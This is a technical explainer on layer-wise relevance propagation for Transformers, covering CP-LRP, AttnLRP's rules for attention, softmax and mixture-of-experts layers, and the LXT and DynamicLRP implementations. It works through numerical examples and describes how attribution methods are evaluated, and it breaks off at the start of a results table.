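Arras and colleagues use this relationship to simplify the software. They rewrite $g(y)$ as $y$ times the ratio $g(y)/y$, treat the ratio as a constant, and run ordinary gradient × input. This leaves the model's output unchanged and avoids dividing relevance by a small number in a linear layer.

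### Where a Transformer breaks these rules

Transformers contain products of two computed quantities, softmax and normalization, and neither basic rule covers them properly.

In a linear layer, one factor of each product is a fixed weight, but in attention both the attention weight and the value vector depend on the input, as do the query and the key. Applying the ε-rule to each factor as if the other were fixed assigns the full relevance to each, so the relevance is counted twice, as it was with gradient × input for $x_1 x_2$. Achtibat and colleagues prove that this doubling occurs in any such matrix product.

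Normalization has the opposite problem under gradient × input. Scaling the whole input up or down leaves the output almost unchanged, so the scores of the inputs nearly cancel out. RMSNorm turns the vector $(3, 4)$ into about $(0.85, 1.13)$. Gradient × input for the first output entry gives 0.54 to the first input and −0.54 to the second, a total of zero for an output of 0.85. Ali and colleagues show that the fraction of relevance that survives LayerNorm is

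$$\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant inside the layer's square root. With $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ and a variance of 1, one millionth of the relevance survives. Many models normalize the last vector just before computing the logits. For the entries of that vector, the gradient × input scores add up to almost zero however large the logit is.

Softmax produces positive outputs even when all its inputs are zero. For example, two attention logits of 0 give two attention weights of 0.5. Every term $J_i x_i$ is then zero, so the whole output comes from $\tilde{b}$. A rule that must assign relevance to the inputs has no natural way to divide it among them.

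Ali and colleagues also calculated how far gradient × input departs from conservation across a whole attention head. The input scores add up to the sum of the output scores plus twice the covariance, under the attention weights, between the attention logits and the value effects. In the "barking" example, with a query from a separate token, that covariance is about −0.78 and the output is 1.2, so the scores of all the inputs, including the query, add up to about −0.35. In their experiment with a Transformer that recognizes handwritten digits, the sum of the gradient × input scores was almost anticorrelated with the output.

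### Earlier attempts

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2017) were the first to apply LRP to a model with attention, in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*. Their model was a recurrent network that translated Chinese into English. In one faulty translation, it wrote "the history of the history of the history". The attention weights cover only the Chinese words, but relevance also covers the English words already written. Ding and colleagues found that the preceding "the" had high relevance for another "history", and concluded that the repetition came partly from the English context. They presented case studies like this one and did not test whether the relevance scores were faithful.

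For a product of single numbers, Ding and colleagues divided the relevance in proportion to the factors, so in $3 \times 2$ the factors receive 60% and 40%. This conserves relevance, but the split can change even when the product stays the same. In $30 \times 0.2$, the first factor receives over 99%. The shares can also become very large when the factors have opposite signs. For example, 0.8 and −0.9 add up to −0.1, so their shares are −800% and 900%. For the attention-weighted sum, Achtibat and colleagues believe that Ding and colleagues used the ordinary linear rule on both factors, which doubles the relevance.

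Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) applied these rules to the Transformer in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*. They wanted to know which heads mattered for translation, so they stopped the propagation at the encoder layer under study and did not compute scores for the input tokens. They also rescaled the relevance across the heads of each layer, so its absolute total does not matter.

LRP ranked a few heads in each layer far above the rest. The top head in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence, even though its largest attention weights were usually low. A separate pruning method gave the ranking some support. It removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads and lowered BLEU, a 100-point measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points. It removed the heads with clear functions last, and LRP had tended to rank those heads highly.

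Chefer and colleagues propagate relevance through all the layers and enforce conservation by rescaling. After a product or a residual addition, they sum the relevance of each of the two inputs and divide the output's relevance between them in proportion to the absolute values of these sums. If the inputs to a residual addition have relevances of 3 and −2 and the output has 1, rescaling changes the inputs' relevances to 0.6 and 0.4. This keeps the total at 1 and prevents relevance values from growing extremely large, but it gives a positive score to an input that lowered the output.

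### Why relevance can explode in softmax

The earlier methods also needed a rule for softmax. According to Achtibat and colleagues, Chefer and colleagues used the identity rule, and Ding and colleagues apparently did too. A 2021 version by Voita, Sennrich and Titov instead divided $\tilde{b}$ equally among the inputs. Both rules conserve relevance at the softmax step but cause problems at the next step.

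Suppose an attention logit of 0.001 is the sum of two query-key products, 2 and −1.999, and its attention weight has a relevance of 0.4. The identity rule passes the 0.4 to the logit. The ε-rule then divides the 0.4 by 0.001 and multiplies the result by each product, so the two products receive relevances of about 800 and −799.6, which still add up to 0.4.

The identity rule is safe for common activation functions because the ratio $g(y)/y$ stays bounded. For SiLU, the function used in Llama's feed-forward layers, the ratio lies between 0 and 1. For softmax, the corresponding ratio is the attention weight divided by the attention logit, which is unbounded as the logit approaches zero.

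Achtibat and colleagues demonstrated the effect on Llama 2-7B. They gave the model a passage about Mount Everest and asked how high an expedition had climbed in 1922. They then explained one digit of its correct answer with four treatments of softmax, keeping the other rules the same. The identity rule and the equal division both produced relevances between about $-10^{15}$ and $10^{15}$, and the heat maps looked like random noise. With CP-LRP's treatment and the team's own, the values stayed between $-4$ and $4$. This comparison varies only the softmax rule and does not rerun the earlier methods in full. However, the team also saw numerical instabilities with the 2021 methods of Voita and of Chefer in preliminary experiments, and it left both out of its main comparison.

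### CP-LRP

Ali and colleagues avoided these problems by not propagating relevance through the softmax. Their method, which later papers call CP-LRP for "conservative propagation", makes two changes.

1. It treats the attention weights as constants. The head's output is then a linear function of the value vectors, and the ε-rule applies.
2. It treats the divisor in each normalization layer as a constant. Division by a constant preserves relevance entry by entry, and the subtraction of the mean in LayerNorm is linear.

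For entry $d$ of the value vector at position $j$, the attention rule is

$$R(v_{jd}) = \sum_i \frac{a_{ij}\, v_{jd}}{\sum_m a_{im}\, v_{md}}\, R(o_{id})$$

CP-LRP assigns zero relevance to the queries and keys. In the "barking" example, it gives 0.4 to "from" and 0.8 to "dog", which match the contributions in the first table and add up to the output of 1.2. Unlike ALTI-Logit, CP-LRP continues through the feed-forward layers, so when a feed-forward neuron after "this" raises the logit of "movie", it can send that relevance back to "this".

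Ali and colleagues implemented both rules by marking the attention weights and divisors as constants and then running gradient × input. This took 0.012 seconds per film-review sentence, compared with 0.017 for ordinary gradient × input, because the program computes fewer derivatives. In their experiments, the scores added up to nearly the model's output, and Ali and colleagues attributed the small differences to biases. The activation functions may also have contributed, since this version used their ordinary gradients instead of the identity rule. Arras and colleagues credit a 2023 paper by Eberle and colleagues with the first LRP implementation for a complete Transformer.

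In the perturbation tests of Ali and colleagues, the normalization rule produced most of the improvement over gradient × input, and freezing the attention weights added much less. CP-LRP's good results are therefore only weak evidence that attention weights should be assigned no relevance.

#### The case for constant weights and divisors

Freezing one factor comes from work on recurrent networks, where a gate between 0 and 1 multiplies a signal. Arras and colleagues call the corresponding LRP rule "signal-take-all". Similarly, an attention weight controls how much of a value vector passes through, and the value vector supplies the content. *HiLRP* (2026), a method for image Transformers, still uses this approach. Its baseline rule splits relevance equally between two factors, but its experiments rely on a version that treats one factor as a fixed gate.

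Ali and colleagues introduced the constant divisor as a practical fix. Achtibat and colleagues later derived the same rule from a Taylor expansion at zero, where each output entry depends on only one input entry, which therefore receives all the relevance. But the linear approximation at zero is very poor. With $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, the slope at zero is 1,000, so if an entry is 1 before and after normalization, the linear term is 1,000 and the remainder $\tilde{b}$ is −999. The derivation yields the rule only because it assigns this remainder to the input as well. A better reason to keep the rule is that it preserves relevance where gradient × input loses nearly all of it.

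#### What CP-LRP leaves out

CP-LRP treats the normalization divisor as a constant, so it does not account for how one contribution can weaken another by making the whole vector longer. In the vector $(3, 4)$, the second entry lowers the normalized value of the first, but CP-LRP assigns it no relevance for this effect.

Holding the attention weights constant causes a larger problem, because where a head attends can decide the answer. Suppose the prompt is "Ann has the key and Bob has the map. Who has the map?" A head at the last position might use a query that encodes "map" to attend to "Bob" and copy the name. CP-LRP assigns the relevance of this head's contribution to the value vector at "Bob" and none to the query, although a question about the key would have led the head to attend to "Ann". The word "map" in the question gets relevance only if its information also reaches the output through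 value vectors or residual connections.

CP-LRP also leaves out the competition between tokens for attention weight. It gives "from" a relevance of 0.4, whereas gradient × input gave it −0.38 in the small classifier because "from" takes weight away from "dog".

CP-LRP also cannot identify which query and key neurons made a head attend to a particular token, because it sends no relevance to the queries and keys. AttnLRP was designed to identify these neurons by sending part of the relevance back through the attention weights.

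## How AttnLRP carries relevance through attention

AttnLRP keeps most of CP-LRP. It applies the ε-rule to linear layers and the identity rule to activation functions, and it passes relevance through the division in normalization layers unchanged. The two methods differ in attention, where CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants. Achtibat and colleagues instead split the relevance of each weighted value between the weight and the value, then propagate the weight's share back through the softmax to the queries and keys.

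A very small head is enough to show each step. It attends to two tokens with attention logits of 2 and 0, and their value vectors have a single entry each, 1 for the first token and 3 for the second. The exponentials of the attention logits are about 7.389 and 1, so

$$a_1 = \frac{7.389}{8.389} \approx 0.881, \qquad a_2 \approx 0.119, \qquad o = 0.881\cdot 1 + 0.119\cdot 3 \approx 1.238$$

Suppose this output is the quantity to explain, so it starts with a relevance of 1.238. CP-LRP would give 0.881 to the first value, 0.358 to the second, and none to the attention logits.

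### The product of weights and values

The output of a head is a sum of products. AttnLRP applies the ε-rule to the sum, as CP-LRP does, and the two products receive 0.881 and 0.358. AttnLRP then splits each product's relevance equally between the attention weight and the value. The first weight and value get 0.440 each, and the second weight and value get 0.179 each.

One justification for the equal split is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. A player's share is the rise in the payoff when that player joins, averaged over all the orders in which the players could join one at a time. Here the players are the factors, the payoff is their product, and Achtibat and colleagues count a factor that has not yet joined as zero. In $3 \times 2$, the product stays at zero when the first factor joins and rises to 6 when the second joins. Each factor joins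 second in one of the two orders, so each gets an average share of 3. With $N$ factors, the product stays at zero until the last one joins. Each factor is last in $1/N$ of the orders, so each gets $1/N$ of the product.

A Taylor expansion at the actual inputs leads to the same split. For $3 \times 2$, gradient × input gives each factor a score of 6, which leaves a remainder of −6. Dividing the remainder equally between the factors reduces each score to 3, and so does dropping it and rescaling the scores to sum to 6.

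Unlike the proportional rule of Ding and colleagues, the equal split does not depend on the sizes of the factors. But *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that the equal split can give different attributions to networks that compute the same function.

For a whole head, with $o_{id}$ as entry $d$ of the output at position $i$, the two steps combine into

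$$R(a_{ij}) = \sum_d \frac{a_{ij}\, v_{jd}}{2\,o_{id} + \varepsilon}\, R(o_{id}), \qquad R(v_{jd}) = \sum_i \frac{a_{ij}\, v_{jd}}{2\,o_{id} + \varepsilon}\, R(o_{id})$$

The second formula is CP-LRP's rule for value vectors with an extra 2 in the denominator. If a head's output has the same relevance under both methods, AttnLRP gives the value vectors half the relevance that CP-LRP does. In the example, the value vectors receive 0.619 in total, and the attention weights receive the other 0.619.

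### The softmax

Each attention weight depends on every attention logit. Raising one logit increases its own weight and reduces all the others:

$$\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial s_i} = \begin{cases} a_i(1-a_i) & \text{if } i = j\\ -a_i a_j & \text{if } i \ne j \end{cases}$$

Achtibat and colleagues multiply these slopes by the logits, which turns each attention weight into a linear part and a remainder:

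$$a_j = a_j\Bigl(s_j - \sum_i a_i s_i\Bigr) + \tilde b_j$$

They then divide the relevance of $a_j$ in proportion to the terms on the right. Logit $i$ receives $s_i(1-a_i)R(a_i)$ from its own weight and $-s_i a_i R(a_j)$ from each of the others, which add up to

$$R(s_i) = s_i\Bigl(R(a_i) - a_i \sum_j R(a_j)\Bigr)$$

The bracket compares the relevance of a token's weight with the share it would have if relevance followed attention exactly. In the example the first token has 88% of the attention, but its weight has only 71% of the relevance of the weights (0.440 out of 0.619). The bracket is therefore negative, and

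$$R(s_1) = 2\,(0.440 - 0.881 \times 0.619) \approx -0.210$$

The negative sign is correct because the first value, 1, is less than the output, 1.238, so attending more to the first token lowers the output. Raising the first logit from 2 to 2.1 increases the token's weight from 0.881 to 0.891 and lowers the output to about 1.218. CP-LRP gave this token only a positive score because it counts only the contribution of the token's value.

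The bracket is positive for the second logit, since attending more to the larger value would raise the output. But the formula multiplies the bracket by the logit, which is 0, so the second logit receives no relevance.

### Why the softmax gets a bias

The attention weights had a relevance of 0.619 and passed −0.210 to the logits. The difference, 0.829, went to the remainder terms $\tilde b_j$, which act as a bias.

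Achtibat and colleagues argue that the relevance rule for softmax needs a bias term. Products and RMSNorm return zero when all their inputs are zero, so it makes sense to assign their whole output to the inputs. Softmax returns positive weights even when its inputs are all zero, which they compare to the output a linear layer produces from its bias alone.

The alternatives all conserve relevance among the logits, but each has a defect that the example makes visible.

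| Treatment of the remainder | First logit | Second logit | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps its relevance (AttnLRP) | −0.210 | 0 | 0.829 |
| Divide it equally among the logits | 0.205 | 0.415 | 0 |
| Identity rule | 0.440 | 0.179 | 0 |
| Leave it out and rescale | 0.619 | 0 | 0 |

Equal division and the identity rule assign relevance to the second logit, although its value is zero. The next backward step divides this relevance by the logit's value, which caused the explosion in the Mount Everest example. Omitting the remainder avoids the explosion but gives the first logit a large positive score, even though raising that logit lowers the output. Achtibat and colleagues warn about such sign flips in general.

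AttnLRP's softmax rule is stable because the relevance it gives a logit contains the logit as a factor, which cancels when the next step divides by the logit. In the earlier example, an attention logit of 0.001 was the sum of two products, 2 and −1.999. If the bracket in the softmax rule is 0.2, the logit gets a relevance of 0.0002, and the products get 0.4 and −0.3998. Under the identity rule, they received about 800 and −799.6.

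The remainder is only partly like an ordinary bias, because a linear layer has the same bias for every input. In the example the remainders are about 0.671 and 0.329, but with both logits at zero the softmax output would be 0.5 and 0.5. The remainder also contains the error of the linear approximation, as Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge, and this error depends on the prompt. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) adopts the AttnLRP rules but leaves out the bias share on the grounds that it carries no input-specific information, which is not quite true for softmax.

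### What conservation then means

The full account for the head is

$$\underbrace{0.619}_{\text{values}} \; \underbrace{-\,0.210}_{\text{attention logits}} \; \underbrace{+\,0.829}_{\text{softmax bias}} \;=\; 1.238$$

AttnLRP conserves relevance only if one counts the softmax bias as an extra neuron, as Bach and colleagues did with the biases of linear layers. The relevance assigned to the input tokens alone does not add up to the whole output. Here the values and logits together pass on 0.409, about a third of the relevance that entered the head. Arras and colleagues acknowledge that the softmax rule does not conserve relevance between that layer's outputs and inputs, and they accept the bias as the justification.

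The tokens' scores may add up to much less than the logit, or to more, so a token whose score is a quarter of the logit may not necessarily account for a quarter of what the tokens contributed. Comparing tokens with one another is safer. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses AttnLRP to study language model errors because of the method's faithfulness, while noting that it relaxes strict conservation.

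### Queries, keys and the rest of the layer

An attention logit is a scaled sum of products, $\sum_r q_r k_r / \sqrt{d_k}$, so AttnLRP treats it like the weighted sum of values. It uses the ε-rule to divide the logit's relevance among the products, then splits each product's share equally between its query and key entries.

Suppose $d_k = 4$ and the products of the query and first key entries are 6, −2, 0 and 0. They add up to 4, and dividing by $\sqrt{4}$ gives the first logit, 2. Its relevance of −0.210 splits into −0.315 for the product of 6 and 0.105 for the product of −2. Each product's relevance is split equally between the query and the first key, so each receives −0.105 in total. The second key receives no relevance because its logit has none.

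Queries, keys and values are linear functions of the vectors at their positions, so the ε-rule carries their relevance back to those vectors. The query belongs to the position whose output the head is computing, while the keys and values belong to the positions it attends to. If the projections have no biases and the query comes from a separate token, the first token receives a relevance of 0.440 − 0.105 = 0.335, the second receives 0.179 and the query's token receives −0.105.

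The same calculation works for the "barking" example, where "from" had an attention weight of 0.8 and "dog" had 0.2. With the query again coming from a separate token, the three methods give these scores:

| Method | "from" | "dog" | Query's token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Gradient × input | −0.38 | 0.80 | −0.78 | −0.35 |
| AttnLRP | 0.01 | 0.40 | −0.19 | 0.21 |

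AttnLRP gives "from" almost nothing, because the support from its value vector and the attention it takes away from "dog" nearly cancel. In the one-layer classifier that Lopardo and colleagues analyzed, the score of a token would be

$$\tfrac12\, a_t\phi_t + \tfrac14\, a_t s_t(\phi_t - f)$$

Gradient × input has the same two terms without the fractions. AttnLRP splits relevance equally between the value and the attention weight, so the value term is multiplied by a half. It then splits the attention weight's share equally between the query and the key, so the key term is multiplied by a quarter. AttnLRP therefore includes competition between tokens, which CP-LRP ignores, but gives it half as much emphasis relative to the value term as gradient × input does.

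#### When a head attends to one token

In "Ann has the key and Bob has the map. Who has the map?", CP-LRP gives no relevance to the query, although the query decides which name the head copies. Suppose the attention logit is 2 for "Bob" and 0 for "Ann", and the value's effect on the answer "Bob" is 1 for "Bob" and 0 for "Ann". The head then adds 0.881 to the output logit. AttnLRP gives 0.440 to the value at "Bob" and 0.052 to the query, so the word "map" in the question can get some relevance through this head.

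But the query's share shrinks as the head concentrates its attention on one token. With an attention logit of 6 for "Bob", the attention weight is 0.998 and the query gets only 0.004. When an attention weight is close to 1, the softmax is nearly flat, so the bias absorbs almost all the relevance that reaches it. Achtibat and colleagues point out that half of the relevance inside attention still passes through the values, where the method behaves much like CP-LRP. This preserves the score of "Bob" but doesn't raise the score of "map".

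The final softmax, which turns a model's output logits into probabilities, has no such second route, so Achtibat and colleagues remove it and start from the output logit. To explain a probability instead, they suggest raising the temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax, to keep the softmax from saturating. They did not test this.

#### Residual connections, normalization and gates

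Relevance reaches a head through the residual addition and the output matrix $W_O$, and AttnLRP applies the ε-rule to both. The addition divides relevance between the existing vector and the attention block's output in proportion to their contributions. The part that enters a head is halved on its way to the values, while the part that follows the residual connection is not. Relevance that reaches a token through the values of two successive heads is therefore halved twice.

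AttnLRP treats normalization layers in the same way as CP-LRP, so each entry of the vector keeps its relevance.

The feed-forward layers of Llama models contain another product. They compute

$$W_3\bigl(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_1 x)\odot W_2 x\bigr)$$

where the SiLU branch acts as a gate on the other. AttnLRP splits the relevance of this product equally and then applies the identity rule to SiLU. The same step appears in research on circuits, the small sets of components behind a particular behavior. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it the LRP half rule and implements it by halving the gradients through the product.

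Ali and colleagues had not discussed gated layers, so for their comparison Achtibat and colleagues extended CP-LRP by holding the gate constant and sending all the relevance through the other branch.

AttnLRP uses the ε-rule for linear layers in language models, where it proved sufficient. In image Transformers the ε-rule gave noisy heat maps, so AttnLRP uses the γ-rule for many of their linear layers instead. The γ-rule gives extra weight to the terms that have the same sign as the neuron's output, but it adds a setting that researchers have to tune for each model.

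### Mixture-of-experts layers

A mixture-of-experts model replaces a feed-forward layer with several, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Mixtral 8x7b, which Achtibat and colleagues tested, has eight experts per layer and uses two. A small linear router scores the experts, keeps the top $k$ and applies a softmax to their scores. With $g_e$ for the resulting weight of expert $e$, the layer computes

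$$y = \sum_{e\,\in\,\text{top }k} g_e\, \mathrm{FFN}_e(x)$$

This weighted sum has the same form as an attention head's output, with router weights in place of attention weights and expert outputs in place of values, so AttnLRP needs no new rule. If the two chosen experts have router scores of 2 and 0 and outputs of 1 and 3, the relevances are the same as in the earlier example. The expert outputs get 0.440 and 0.179, and the higher router score gets −0.210 because raising it would lower the output. The ε-rule then carries the relevance of the router scores back to the token's vector. The AttnLRP paper compares this method with a version of CP-LRP that holds the router weights constant, and in its tests on Mixtral, results improved when relevance was also propagated through the router.

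AttnLRP has no rule for the router's selection of experts. Experts that the router does not select contribute nothing to the sum, so they get no relevance. A word that changed which expert was selected can receive relevance for its effect on the selected experts' final weights, but not for its effect on the selection.

Holding the selection fixed does have an advantage. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) examined integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the actual one. A mixture-of-experts model selects its experts again at each point on this path, and the scores fail to add up to the change in output. Freezing the selection reduced the discrepancy. AttnLRP avoids this problem because it uses only the actual input, for which the selection is already fixed.

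### Relevance for internal neurons

Relevance passes through every neuron in the model on its way to the tokens, so one backward pass also scores the neurons. Researchers can then rank them by their relevance to a particular prediction.

A high score does not reveal what a neuron responds to. Achtibat and colleagues use three further steps to find out:

1. They collect the texts that activate the neuron most strongly, in their case from summaries of Wikipedia articles.
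2. They run AttnLRP again, starting from the neuron's activation instead of an output logit, to see which words in those texts activate it.
3. They compute the neuron's direct effect on the vocabulary. A feed-forward neuron adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, and the dot product of that vector with $u_w$ measures how much it promotes the word $w$.

This is how they found the neuron behind the ice bear example. After the first three layers of Phi-1.5, the neurons most relevant to the prediction "Arctic" were mostly in the middle layers, and neuron 3948 in layer 17 stood out. It responded to sentences about freezing temperatures, and its vector promoted "freezing" (1.07), "Arctic" (0.76) and "skiing" (0.55). They found the neuron for sweets the same way, using the prompt "Children love to eat sugar and".

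The move to the candy store shows that these neurons can steer the output. It is weaker evidence that neuron 3948 originally produced "Arctic", because the researchers changed both neurons at once. In another test, amplifying a third neuron, which responded to dryness, changed the answer to "desert". These are selected examples, as are a neuron for railways and one for teachers accused of misconduct. Achtibat and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how many neurons have such a clear meaning.

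AttnLRP can score the neurons in queries and keys as well, but the examples in the original paper all come from feed-forward layers.

Other researchers have built on the neuron scores. *CRANE* (2026) adds up the relevance of each feed-forward neuron over the tokens of a text to find neurons that serve a particular language. *RelP* (2025) uses LRP to estimate the effect of replacing a component's activation with its activation on a different prompt. Running the model again for every component would be slow, so the method multiplies the difference between the two activations by a coefficient from the backward pass of LRP. Like any linear estimate, the result can miss effects that a real replacement would reveal.

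### One modified backward pass

Achtibat and colleagues published their code as LXT, short for "LRP eXplains Transformers". The original version replaced the backward computation of every operation with an explicit relevance rule. Arras and colleagues then showed that modifying a few gradients makes ordinary gradient × input give the same scores.

They had already rewritten activation functions for CP-LRP. For the equal split they write a product as

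$$z = \tfrac12 z_a z_b + \bigl[\tfrac12 z_a z_b\bigr]_{\text{constant}}$$

and tell the software to treat the bracket as a constant. The value of $z$ stays the same, but the gradient that reaches each factor is only half as large. Since $R(z) = z\,\partial f/\partial z$, multiplying the new gradient by the factor gives

$$R(z_a) = z_a\cdot \tfrac12 z_b\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial z} = \tfrac12 R(z)$$

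The softmax rule needs no change at all, because a Taylor expansion at the actual logits is already gradient × input for that layer.

| Operation | AttnLRP rule | Change to ordinary gradient × input |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer, addition | ε-rule (with ε = 0) | None |
| Product of two computed quantities | Equal split | Halve the gradient |
| Softmax | Linear part plus bias | None |
| Activation function $g(y)$ | Identity | Use $g(y)/y$ as the slope |
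| Division in normalization | Identity | Hold the divisor constant |

For the head from the beginning of this section, halving the product makes the slope of the output 0.5 with respect to the first attention weight and 1.5 with respect to the second. The ordinary softmax derivative for the first logit is then $0.881 \times 0.119 \times (0.5 - 1.5) \approx -0.105$. Multiplying this by the logit of 2 gives −0.210, which matches the earlier result.

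This version is faster because it doesn't compute a relevance score at every step. Arras and colleagues measured speedups over the original LXT of 1.8 to 2 times for BERT-base and 1.5 to 1.6 times for Llama 3.2 1B, using sentences with a singular or plural verb.

LXT has since adopted the method as its recommended mode. According to LXT's *Quickstart*, a user

1. patches the model's code, which changes the gradients but not the predictions;
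2. runs the prompt and picks an output logit;
3. runs one backward pass from that logit;
4. multiplies each token's embedding by its gradient, entry by entry, and adds up the results.

The guide then divides all scores by the largest absolute score before drawing the heat map. This makes the colors easy to compare within one text, but it discards the total relevance, so two heat maps can look equally strong even if their totals differ greatly.

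The guide's example for BERT is a grammar classifier that wrongly labels a sentence containing "they has" as acceptable. In the heat map for "acceptable", the relevance of "has" is negative. The guide infers that the model detected the mistake, but too weakly to change the classification. This is plausible, but one heat map can't confirm it.

Most of GPT-2's output logits are negative, which can reverse the signs in the heat map, especially with short prompts. LXT recommends starting the backward pass with 1 at the chosen word and $-1/N$ at each of the others, where $N$ is the size of the vocabulary. This explains roughly how far the chosen logit lies above the average logit, a difference that does not depend on an arbitrary zero point.

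LXT's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers* lists support for Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2, BERT, GPT-2 and image Transformers. It marks Qwen 3 as experimental, with attributions skewed toward the first token, which is usually the attention sink. It also describes LRP as patented and free only for personal and scientific use. *Debug XAI*, a toolkit for analyzing model errors, builds on LXT and adds a configuration for OLMo 3.

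### Time and memory

Unlike leave-one-out, AttnLRP does not need more passes for a longer prompt, though each pass takes longer.

AttnLRP's backward pass uses values from the forward pass, such as the attention weights and the inputs to each activation function. Storing these values for every layer takes memory in proportion to the number of layers. Checkpointing reduces this memory use. In a 64-layer model, for example, the software could store the vectors at only eight evenly spaced layers, then recompute one block of eight layers at a time during the backward pass and discard each block after use. Memory then grows with the square root of the number of layers, and the total work rises to two forward passes and one backward pass.

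AttnLRP can run out of memory on prompts that perturbation can process. Achtibat and colleagues compared the two methods on Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, using prompts of up to 4,096 tokens and four GPUs with 160 GB of memory in total. On the larger model, AttnLRP ran out of memory on the longest prompts, while perturbation handled every length. They also could not use FlashAttention, which computes attention faster and without storing the full table of attention weights, because their implementation needed access to that table. At 4,096 tokens, the table has almost 17 million entries per head.

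### Rules for the recorded computation

LXT needs a patch for every family of models, and developers have to write a new one whenever an architecture changes. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, try to avoid this with DynamicLRP. Libraries like PyTorch record every basic operation of a forward pass, such as an addition or matrix product, in a computation graph that they later use to compute gradients. DynamicLRP goes backward through this graph and applies a relevance rule to each operation. It has rules for 47 operations and needs no model-specific code.

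The difficulty is that the graph stores only what the gradients require. The gradient of $a + b$ is 1 for both inputs, so PyTorch does not keep $a$ and $b$, but a rule that divides relevance between them needs their values. Transformers have such an addition at every residual connection. DynamicLRP handles the problem in four steps:

1. At the addition it creates a placeholder, which Lee and Millan Arias call a promise, and puts the relevance on hold.
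2. It continues backward along both branches until it finds operations that did store their values.
3. From those values it recomputes $a$ and $b$.
4. It divides the relevance and carries both shares to the points that the search had reached.

Residual connections can deadlock this process, because one branch may need a value that can only be reached through the other. The program then continues the search to get that value, but doesn't pass the relevance on until the other branch has reached the same point. Modified gradient × input doesn't have this problem because it doesn't require division at additions.

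Lee and Millan Arias checked the graphs of 15 models, including Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 0.6B, the speech model Whisper and Mamba, which is not a Transformer. DynamicLRP had a rule for 31,440 of the 31,465 operations, or 99.92%. This figure measures how much of a model DynamicLRP can process, not whether its rules produce good attributions for that model.

The rules also differ from LXT's in places. For additions, LXT uses the ε-rule, so if the output of $5 + (-2) = 3$ has a relevance of 3, the inputs receive 5 and −2. The rule that Lee and Millan Arias describe splits relevance in proportion to the inputs' absolute values, which gives about 2.14 and 0.86, so the negative input gets a positive score. Two LRP implementations can therefore give the same input scores with opposite signs.

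On a standard image Transformer, DynamicLRP explained 9.7 images per second and AttnLRP 6.0, but DynamicLRP used 1.6 GB of memory to AttnLRP's 0.96 GB because it keeps the entire computation graph. For this comparison, Lee and Millan Arias skipped the softmax and sent relevance only through the final matrix product of each attention block. DynamicLRP's speed advantage was therefore measured without the computation needed to carry relevance back to the queries and keys.

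## How attribution methods are tested and how they compare

Nobody knows how much each token contributes to a large language model's output, so researchers have to test attribution methods indirectly. They can remove the tokens that a method ranks highest and record how the output changes, or they can compare the ranking with evidence that someone marked in the text beforehand.

### Removing tokens in order of relevance

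A perturbation test usually goes like this:

1. Score every token for a chosen output.
2. Replace the highest-scoring token with something neutral, such as an embedding of zeros, and run the model again. Then replace the second-highest as well, and so on. If the ranking is good, the output falls quickly.
3. Go back to the original text and replace the lowest-scoring tokens first. Now the output should hold up until near the end.
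4. Measure the area between the two curves.

Suppose the logit for "barking" is 10, and four words contribute fixed amounts to it: 5 from "dog", 3 from "stop", 2 from "from" and nothing from "the". Ranking A lists the words in this order. Ranking B moves "from" to the top, as a heat map of attention weights might.

| Words removed | A, most relevant first | A, least relevant first | B, most relevant first | B, least relevant first |
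|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gaps between A's two curves are 5, 6 and 5. They add up to 16, and dividing by the four steps gives a score of 4. For B the gaps are 2, 4 and 2, so the score is 2. Reversing A's ranking would give a score of −4, and random rankings score zero on average.

A perturbation test depends only on the order in which a method ranks the tokens. Multiplying all the scores by ten would not change the result, so the test can't show whether a method conserves relevance. Correct negative scores do improve the result. If a word counts against the output, a good method ranks it last, and removing the lowest-ranked tokens first then raises the output above its starting value.

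Removing the lowest-ranked tokens leaves the highest-ranked ones in place, so the third step also tests whether the top tokens are enough to support the prediction. Many papers report the two halves separately, as comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

The score depends on the model as well as on the ranking. For example, if a model's logit is 10 when all four words are present and 0 otherwise, both curves drop to zero at the first removal, so every ranking scores zero, including a correct one. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows with small models that the highest and lowest possible scores depend on a model's inner workings, so comparing raw scores across models is misleading. The paper rescales each score to the range between these limits, but finding them takes a lot of computation.

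### Checking against marked evidence

SQuAD v2 is a set of questions about short passages, with the answer marked in the passage. For questions the model answered correctly, Achtibat and colleagues checked how often the token with the highest relevance lay inside the marked answer. They also computed the intersection over union (IoU), the number of tokens that are both marked and positively scored divided by the number that are marked, positively scored, or both. If the answer has three tokens and a method gives positive scores to those three and seven others, the IoU is 0.3.

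Both measures assume that the model relied only on the marked answer. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't entirely accurate and describe the test as one of plausibility. If the model also used the wording of the question, or something it remembered from training, a faithful explanation would score lower for including it. A perturbation test doesn't need this assumption, because it compares the ranking only with the model's own behavior.

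### The AttnLRP comparison of 2024

Achtibat and colleagues used both kinds of test when they introduced AttnLRP. The two Llama columns below give the area between the perturbation curves, one for classifying film reviews and the other for predicting the next word of Wikipedia text. The SQuAD columns give the accuracy of the top token, with the IoU in parentheses.

| Method | Llama 2-7B, reviews | Llama 2-7B, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7b, SQuAD v2 | Flan-T5-XL, SQuAD v2 |
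|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 (0.09) | 0.03 (0.08) |
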